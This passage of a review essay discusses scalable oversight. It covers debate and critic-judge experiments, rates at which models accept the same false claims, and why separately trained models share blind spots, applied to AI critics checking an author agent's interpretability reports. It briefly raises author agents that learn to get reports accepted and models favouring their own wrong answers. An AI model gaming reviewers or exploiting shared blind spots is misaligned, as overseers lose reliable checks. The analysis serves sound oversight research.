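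A chain of ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 50% chance of being wrong. If Alice is honest, she is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is subdivided. With three subdivisions, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain, so training would give her little reason to make arguments like the chain.

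These are mathematical guarantees, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. Nobody has shown that language models trained this way would behave as the theorem assumes. But the stability condition suggests that, in mechanism reports, several separate tests of a claim are easier to defend than a long argument in which every step has to hold.

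### Human and model judges in 2026

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three short turns each. Judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. The researchers selected judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

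In the main debate experiment, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, accuracy fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison puts consultancy at a disadvantage because the researchers sometimes assigned the model the false answer, with no opponent to challenge it.

The 16-point rise may not mean that the debate helped judges identify the right answer. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is compatible with guessing between the two answers. A debate that only confused the judges could have raised their accuracy from 41% to about 50% by making them guess.

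A second group makes that explanation less likely. These judges' accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with one another. They had started near 50%, so confusion alone wouldn't explain the rise. But the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The table shows how six model judges did on the same kind of question when given no instructions about what to believe.

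| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Among the model judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate. Gemma, a much smaller model, fell from nearly three-quarters correct to no better than chance. Most of the model judges still ended up much more accurate than the human judges because they already knew many of the facts. For the same reason, they had less to learn from a debate, and a persuasive false argument could mislead them on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

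Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because they told the models both to argue from an assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

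### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a form of debate closer to the review of a mechanism report. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct.

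The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which only the proposer argued. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
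|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself after seeing the critique. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Because these two factors varied together, the experiment can't show which mattered more. The gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

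Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. A critic of mechanism reports also has the job of helping judges reject wrong claims, because the author agent has already argued for its claim.

In those pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, so further rounds of argument added almost nothing. On code, adding a second independent model to argue for an answer didn't produce the same gain as adding a critic. Someone with a limited budget would therefore do better to pay for one careful critique and a judge who checks it than for a long debate.

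### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Debaters have a reason to keep defending a bad position. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let them change their minds. The study used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. In each round, the models identified the specific premise or step they disagreed about, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the discussion and gave the final answer.

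| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither model could change its answer | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which the models could change their answers | 62.1% |

Debate more than doubled the judges' unaided accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the arguments were good. Exactly one of the two models was right on each question, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Judges did no better than that with debate, and they did worse than when they were shown each model's argument separately.

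The discussions did better, though always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The judge rarely had to choose between answers, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from models that agreed on the wrong answer.

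Discussion's advantage over debate also depended on the judge. With one pair of models, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by about 3 points for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict between the models. They also assume that the models are trying to be honest, which might not be true of an author agent that has learned to get its reports accepted.

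### Why do the results differ?

Some debates give judges new information, while others only give them arguments about information they already have. In early experiments with questions about short stories, debates of only one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes longer debates in which the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't read, and these led to better verdicts than consultancy. A quotation is useful even to a judge who is poor at weighing arguments. Carro and colleagues think their model judges gained so little from debate because they already knew most of the facts.

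The difference in ability between debater and judge probably matters too. A critic no better than the judge has little to add, and a very weak judge may not be able to use the critique. This fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been too close in ability to the debaters, and for Gemma, which was far below them. This explanation is tentative because Carro and colleagues didn't vary this difference separately, and because their human judges still improved despite knowing little about the topics.

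The rules also affect how much a judge can learn from an objection. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one always had to argue for something false. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer. If a critic must object to every claim, its objection is no evidence that the claim is false, and the judge can rely only on the argument it makes. An objection to a mechanism claim gives the judge more information if the critic was free to approve the claim.

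The studies measure different things, so a gain of 10 points in one isn't equivalent to a gain of 10 points in another. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study started below 50% because of how the researchers chose them, while the model judges started near 90%. Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which two strong models disagreed.

None of these 2026 experiments used claims about mechanisms, so applying their results to interpretability is partly guesswork. A judge reading a mechanism report often hasn't seen the code, the full results or the network's behaviour on other prompts. An objection that quotes a line of code would resemble a quotation from the hidden story, and even a weak judge might use it well. An objection that the evidence doesn't justify the word "computes" is more like a disputed exam question. Elasky and colleagues suggest debate might help when an experiment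 has a hidden confound (another factor that could explain the result), but they didn't test such a case.

### Replacing an argument with an experiment

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over most debaters because they can often run another test on the network.

An author agent studies one attention head on 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The head raises the score for "Mary" by 2.0 on average and hardly affects "John". The agent reports that the head copies the right name. The critic objects that the right name comes first in all 100 sentences, so the head may be copying whichever name comes first.

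More argument about those sentences won't help, because both explanations predict the same result for every sentence in the report. The author agent could cite published work on heads that copy names, and the critic could point out that the head always attends to the same place, but a judge would still be choosing between two plausible explanations.

The two models therefore look for a sentence where the explanations predict different results. Swapping the first two names is enough.

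| Explanation | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies the right name | Raises "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| The head copies the first name | Raises "Mary" | Raises "John" |

Before running the test, the author agent and the critic agree on how to measure the result. They will use 100 new sentences with the names swapped. They will measure how much this head adds to each name's score, because the whole model could still answer "Mary" by using other heads. They will record the two amounts separately, because the gap between the names' scores would also grow if the head lowered the score for "John". The author agent's explanation passes if the head raises the right name's score by at least 1.0 and the other name's by less than 0.3. The critic's explanation passes if the reverse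 happens. Any other result counts against both.

Suppose the head raises "John" by 1.9 and "Mary" by 0.1. The judge can reject the author agent's claim by comparing these two numbers with the limits set beforehand. If the model still answers "Mary", another component must be supplying the right name, and the author agent has to look for it.

The critic hasn't fully proved its own explanation either. The first name is also the second word in every sentence, so the head might be copying whatever word is in that position. Adding "Yesterday" to the start of each sentence would make the name the third word and so distinguish the two explanations.

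If the head had raised "Mary" instead, the critic's objection would have failed, but the author agent's claim would still need more evidence. Mary is both the name that appears only once and the person who isn't giving the drink. The head could depend on either fact, and swapping the names wouldn't show which.

A test like this requires much less skill from the judge than a debate does. If two answers are equally likely, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time raises the odds of the chosen answer to about 1.4 to 1. If a test gives the predicted result 95% of the time when an explanation is true and 5% of the time when its rival is true, that result raises the odds to 19 to 1, even if the judge can't tell a good argument from a persuasive one.

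Writing down the predictions before the test also stops either side from reinterpreting the result. The test can show that both sides are wrong, which is unlikely when two models try to agree. The models in Jiang and colleagues' study also looked for the crux of each dispute, but they could resolve it only through discussion, and they often settled on the wrong answer.

The author agent and the critic can still agree on a bad test. If the code measures the wrong head, both may accept a meaningless result, and a shared error could lead them to overlook the true explanation. Experiments also can't settle some disputes. For example, the two might agree that a circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance but disagree about whether that is enough to explain the behaviour. Testing another prompt won't help, and the judge has to decide what counts as an explanation.

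## How often do two models accept the same false claim?

If the author agent and the critic both accept a false claim, the critic raises no objection and the judge has nothing to decide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and reports measurements of this rate with 15 models on claims about subjects such as arithmetic and film reviews. No comparable measurement exists for mechanism claims.

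### The formula for false agreement

Suppose two models separately judge a set of false claims. Model 1 accepts a share p₁ of them, and model 2 accepts a share p₂. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the share that both accept.

If the models' errors were independent, FA would be p₁ × p₂. To allow for dependence, give each model a score of 1 for every claim it wrongly accepts and 0 for every claim it rejects. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models are wrong, so the average of that product is FA. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

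covariance = FA − p₁p₂

The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A score that equals 1 with probability p, and otherwise 0, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap when the models tend to err on the same claims.

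The error rates also limit how large or small FA can be:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, they must share some errors. For example, if one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 60% of the same set, they must have at least 30% of the set in common.

Coverage, C, is the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

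C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, each model's score has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the second term of the formula is ρ × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16ρ.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A modest correlation of 0.3 more than doubles how often two models accept the same false claim. The correlation matters even more for a mechanism report, because the author agent has already accepted every false claim in it. If the critic and the author agent each accept 20% of false claims overall, then at a correlation of 0.3 the critic would accept 44% of the false claims that the author agent accepts (8.8 of every 20).

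A less correlated critic isn't always better, though. If a replacement's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the author agent's, but it accepts 35% of false claims, false agreement is 8.9%, about the same as before.

### Fifteen models on five datasets

Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open-weight models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. These models make 105 pairs, but two had no results for the film reviews, which left 78 pairs on that dataset. In all, there were 498 combinations of pair and dataset.

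To get each model's verdict, they asked it whether the claim was true and compared its probability of answering "Yes" with a threshold. They also got a verdict from a probe trained on activity in the model's last layer. The table gives results for mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the model's average activity on true claims and on false ones.

| Dataset | What the model judges | Average false agreement | Range across pairs |
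|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | Short factual statements | 4.0% | 0.6–18.4% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive or negative | 6.1% | 2.8–9.5% |
| TruthfulQA | A proposed answer to a question | 10.2% | 1.2–24.2% |
| BoolQ | An answer to a question about a passage | 11.4% | 6.3–18.7% |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 12.9% | 3.2–29.0% |

The average over all 498 combinations was 9.1%, and the errors were positively correlated in every one. On average, disagreement exposed only 43% of the more accurate probe's errors.

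The models' text answers initially had a much higher false agreement rate, 30.2%, partly because the models answered "Yes" too readily. When the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe did, the rate fell to 13.3%. The formula explains the remaining gap.

| How researchers read the verdict | Expected by chance | From correlation | False agreement |
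|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, adjusted | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes reduced false agreement almost entirely by being more accurate, which lowered the chance term. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples and the models that gave the text answers were not.

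### Catching shared errors without an answer key

The formula needs claims already known to be true or false, which a critic of a new finding doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, so we can tell that a model that accepts both has made an error without checking which is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one.

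The consistency floor is the rate at which both models accept both the true and the false claim in a pair. False agreement, the rate at which both models accept the false claim, can't be lower than this. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

Suppose that in the other four pairs, both models accept that 61 is above 72 and deny that it is below. Their answers are wrong but consistent. Analyzing those answers alone can't distinguish this shared error from correct agreement, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on the pair would turn one into the other without changing any recorded answer.

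The floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement with the adjusted text answers, depending on the dataset, but only 5% with mass-mean probes on BoolQ. In 73% of the shared errors on BoolQ, both probes had reversed the pair consistently. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims of each pair, which discouraged contradictions. A more consistent critic could therefore pass this test more often and still share many of the author agent's errors.

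The method also needs pairs of claims that contradict each other, which are harder to write for mechanisms than for numbers. "The head raises the correct name's score" and "The head raises the first name's score" are both true of sentences in which the correct name comes first, so a model that accepts both has made no mistake. "Ablating this head lowers accuracy on these 100 prompts" and "Ablating this head does not lower accuracy on these 100 prompts" would work, because exactly one must be true.

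### How often is an agreement wrong?

The percentages so far are shares of all false claims. Someone reading two favourable verdicts needs to know the share of jointly accepted claims that are false. For the adjusted text answers, this share was 8% to 37% for the typical pair of models on RTE, BoolQ and IMDB, depending on the dataset. Without labels, the consistency floor could establish only 2% to 11%. On Geometry of Truth, the share was below 3%.

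The 37% figure comes from pairs in which half the claims were false, and that share affects how often agreements are wrong. Suppose two models jointly accept 8.8% of false claims and 80% of true ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are false, they jointly accept 44 false claims and 400 true ones, so about 10% of their agreements are wrong. If only 100 are false, they jointly accept about 9 false claims and 720 true ones, and the rate falls to 1.2%. The same two models can therefore be a much better check on careful reports than on careless ones.

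The probes' confidence gives some indication of which jointly accepted claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues ranked these claims by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. This ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes.

They also trained a detector specifically to find shared errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.64 on other datasets. Using activity from both models worked no better than using activity from the better one alone. An expert with limited time could start with the claims a critic accepted least confidently, but would first have to check that this ranking works on mechanism reports.

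### Does choosing a different model family help?

Gorbett and colleagues found that using a critic from another company made the models' errors less correlated but barely changed how many errors they shared. The table includes a second type of probe, based on logistic regression.

| Measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
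| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Part of the explanation is that two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes, but stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes. The fall was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

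The formula shows why the benefit is small. With error rates of 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Rates for individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing the model families does little to predict the rate for a particular pair.

Choosing the least correlated pair of models could increase false agreement. On BoolQ, that pair had 12.8% false agreement, while the best pair had 6.3%. The least correlated models were also weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

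Newer models show a similar pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of easier benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Models from different families clearly don't make independent errors. However, these correlations cover wrong answers to all questions, not just acceptance of false claims, so they don't translate directly into false-agreement rates.

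### Forecasting errors

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

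That conclusion is too strong for the statistic behind it. Both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random forecasts a variance of 1/12. The correlation between the forecasters' errors is

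(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

So two unrelated sets of random numbers would score almost as high as these models. The models weren't guessing, since their average squared error was about half what random numbers would give. But 0.77 doesn't measure how often they made the same mistake, so using it in the false-agreement formula would be an error.

Spiro's averages are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. They had to give a number without explaining their reasoning. Some may also have learned the outcomes in training, although removing 154 suspicious questions left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.78.

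*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compares models' forecasts directly, which avoids counting the same outcome twice. On questions from a 2025 tournament, the strongest general-purpose models made very similar predictions, though Grok 4's differed more from the rest. Models with similar forecasts can all be right, so the similarity doesn't show how often they make the same error either.

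### When the second model reads the first one's argument

Gorbett and colleagues had models judge short claims from fixed datasets. The models answered with a single word and had no tools, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the six models that offered it. A critic reads another model's argument for its conclusions, and it can reason, look up figures and run code before answering. Its errors could be either more or less correlated with the author agent's than these results suggest.

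Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's consistent answers more reliable, but many are still wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers from models that were each asked the same difficult science questions 50 times. When GPT-4.1 mini gave one answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 39% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and in 28% with it. Getting the same verdict from repeated runs of one critic is therefore weak confirmation. The models in the study are older, and newer ones may do better.

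The choice of model family seems to matter more when one model reads another's solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on tasks that included mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Models reasoned step by step about a solution, either their own or another model's, before accepting or rejecting it. They were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or another model in their family had written it. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes.

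Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Checking with a model from a different family gave the largest gains. This is consistent with Gorbett and colleagues' result, because their models had no access to one another's work and so couldn't be biased towards an argument that resembled their own. A critic of mechanism reports does read the author agent's argument, so using a different family may help by more than one percentage point.

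Hiding the argument does not fully solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models check answers to questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. At those odds, a model that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

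MechEvalAgent's rerun also hides the author agent's report, but it has the advantage of producing new measurements, whereas the medical models only looked at the same image again.

A narrower test did better on the images. The model compared the accepted answer with an alternative and identified one visible detail that would distinguish them. It then checked that detail in a fresh session without seeing either answer. This overturned only 24% of the wrong acceptances, along with 12% of the correct ones. A critic could apply the same idea to an attention head by finding a prompt on which two explanations of the head predict different results.

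### How many faults did both reviewers miss?

Bai and colleagues' counts come from interpretability projects and allow a rough estimate of how many failures both the experts and the critic missed. The experts recorded 87 failures and the critic recorded 118. Both lists included 67 of these, so together they found 138 (87 + 118 − 67). Bai and colleagues did not estimate how many were missed. The calculation here uses their counts and a method that ecologists developed for animal populations.

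Suppose an ecologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later catches a second group. If half of the marked animals are in the second group, that group probably includes about half of the population. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to defects found by different inspectors, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes.

Here the experts' 87 failures play the part of the marked animals. The critic found 67 of them, or 77%. If its misses were independent of theirs, it should have found 77% of all failures, so the total would be

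87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

Subtracting the 138 that somebody found leaves about 15 that both missed. A standard correction for small samples, the Chapman estimate, also gives 153.

This estimate is probably too low, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. The experts' list will contain more of the easy ones, so the critic's 77% success on that list overstates its success on the rest. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem with counts of illness. The doctors who enter a diagnosis in hospital records are often also responsible for reporting the case elsewhere. A case missing from one source is then more likely to be missing from the other, so the estimated total is too small.

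The size of the error depends on how correlated the two reviewers' misses are, which nobody has measured. All three rows below fit the observed counts of 87, 118 and 67 exactly.

| Correlation between misses | Total failures | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 162 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 194 | 56 |

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.3 between models. A correlation of 0.3 would nearly quadruple the number of unseen failures, but that figure is only an illustration here because one of these reviewers was human.

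Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. If experts specialise in faults of interpretation and the critic in broken code, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too high. If 20 of the critic's 51 extra failures were false alarms, the estimate of unseen failures would fall from 15 to 9. If the critic found 68 extra failures rather than 51, as the paper's breakdown by area implies, the estimate would rise to 20.

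These figures exclude faults outside the checklist, because the experts and the critic answered the same 23 questions. The excluded faults could easily include an unsuitable control or an overlooked alternative mechanism. More overlap between the experts' list of faults and the critic's would lower the estimate of unseen failures without making the excluded faults any less common.

Two lists also can't show whether their misses are correlated, so the French review recommends using at least three sources. A third reviewer could show, for example, whether the critic tended to miss the same faults that the expert missed.

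## Why do separately trained models share blind spots?

Anyone choosing a critic needs to know why models from different companies make the same mistakes, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the mistakes come from text that every company trains on, a critic from another company will share many of them. If the critic makes them because it has read the author agent's report, hiding the report for part of the review might help.

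Shared blind spots have at least six possible causes. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and chatbot answers, and none comes from critiques of mechanism reports.

| Possible cause | Kind of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Comparisons of finished models, experiments on tiny ones | Plausible, size unknown |
| Similar architecture | One comparison of mid-sized models, experiments on tiny ones | Weak and mixed |
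| Similar post-training | Models compared before and after instruction tuning | Suggestive |
| Training on another model's outputs | Controlled experiment | Strong, but only for preferences between answers |
| Preference for a model's own or familiar text | Controlled comparisons | Real in some models, smaller than first reported |
| The report as shared input | Experiments with shared prompts | Indirect |

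### Which pairs of models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each independently answers 90% of questions correctly, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

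CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. On questions with n options, where the models give the right answer average probabilities of p₁ and p₂,

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

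Suppose two models are certain of every answer, and each is right on 70% of four-option questions. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they give the same answer 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Real models usually spread their probability over several options, so observed agreement is the chance that both would pick the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities.

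Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

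Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

They then estimated what predicts this agreement. The table gives the change in percentage points, and its last row adds up their separate estimates for accuracy.

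| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, models' accuracy mattered far more than their developer to how often they made the same errors. A more accurate critic still makes fewer errors, but a larger share of its remaining errors may be ones the author agent also makes.

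The architecture figure is hard to interpret. The study defined "architecture" as the software class listed on Hugging Face, and many models in one class are modified versions of the same Qwen model. These models share weights and training data as well as a design.

Models from different developers can also be less independent than they appear. Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Google's text-unicorn gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Coincidence seems very unlikely, but the data don't show what connects the two models.

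The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose instead that one of three wrong options is more tempting, and that models which err choose it 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5%. Two such models would give the same answer on 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of the questions they both got wrong, even if they had nothing else in common. This is almost exactly the HELM figure. Models may also favour certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this was the largest pattern across 24 models beyond overall skill, though it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

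Some shared errors may therefore come more from the question than from the models' training. In a mechanism report, for example, a strong logit-lens signal from a component that does nothing could mislead two models that have little in common.

### Does shared training text explain it?

Shared training data is the most obvious cause, since large language models all learn from text on the public web, but its effect is hard to isolate. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four model families made similar errors when describing the world's writing systems. It attributes the errors to shared web text, arguing that the models differ in nearly everything else. That argument is weak because companies also use similar model designs and post-training.

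Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT came out resembled those of the three models across five subject areas (a correlation of 0.87), and suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But with only five subject areas, one unusual area could change the result, and the correlation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Spiro also lists architecture and training on human feedback as possible causes of the models' shared errors, and did not try to separate these causes.

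*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) varied the training text, using web pages, subtitles or news to train copies of a tiny GPT-2. The choice of text affected how the models learned grammar more than their random starting weights did, but the text's influence shrank as training continued. The paper concluded that training data "only very partially explains" the similarities between models.

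That result concerns general grammar, which models learn from any large collection of English. A specialised mistake, such as a wrong label for an attention head, appears in few documents, so it could matter much more whether a model was trained on them.

### Would a critic with a different architecture help?

Goel and colleagues tested this with Mamba, a design that has no attention heads, unlike a transformer, and instead carries a running summary of the text from word to word. They compared Falcon3 Mamba with a Falcon3 transformer from the same developer, and both with Llama and Mistral transformers. All had 7 or 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy. The table gives CAPA scores, and base models are those without instruction tuning.

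| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among base models, the two Falcon models were the most alike despite their different architectures, and every pair agreed more than independent models would. Goel and colleagues tentatively conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, so choosing a critic that isn't a transformer may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

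The same numbers are some evidence that architecture does matter. Replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba lowers the similarity to Llama by more than half, both before and after instruction tuning. But this is only one Mamba model, and its training may also have differed from the Falcon transformer's.

A cleaner experiment would hold the training text fixed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a type of recurrent network) trained on the same text in the same order. The models' behaviour went through consistent phases during training. However, these models had fewer than 170 million parameters, and two models can go through similar phases without ending up with the same false beliefs.

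### Does post-training make models more alike?

Similarity scores in the Mamba comparison rise sharply with instruction tuning. The Falcon transformer's similarity to Llama rises from 0.042 to 0.173, and its similarity to Mistral increases almost sevenfold. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may be using similar instruction data.

Part of the rise could come from CAPA itself, which depends on how confident the models are. For example, two models might always favour the same option on four-option questions and be right half the time.

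| Probability on the favourite | Probability on each other option | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 97% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

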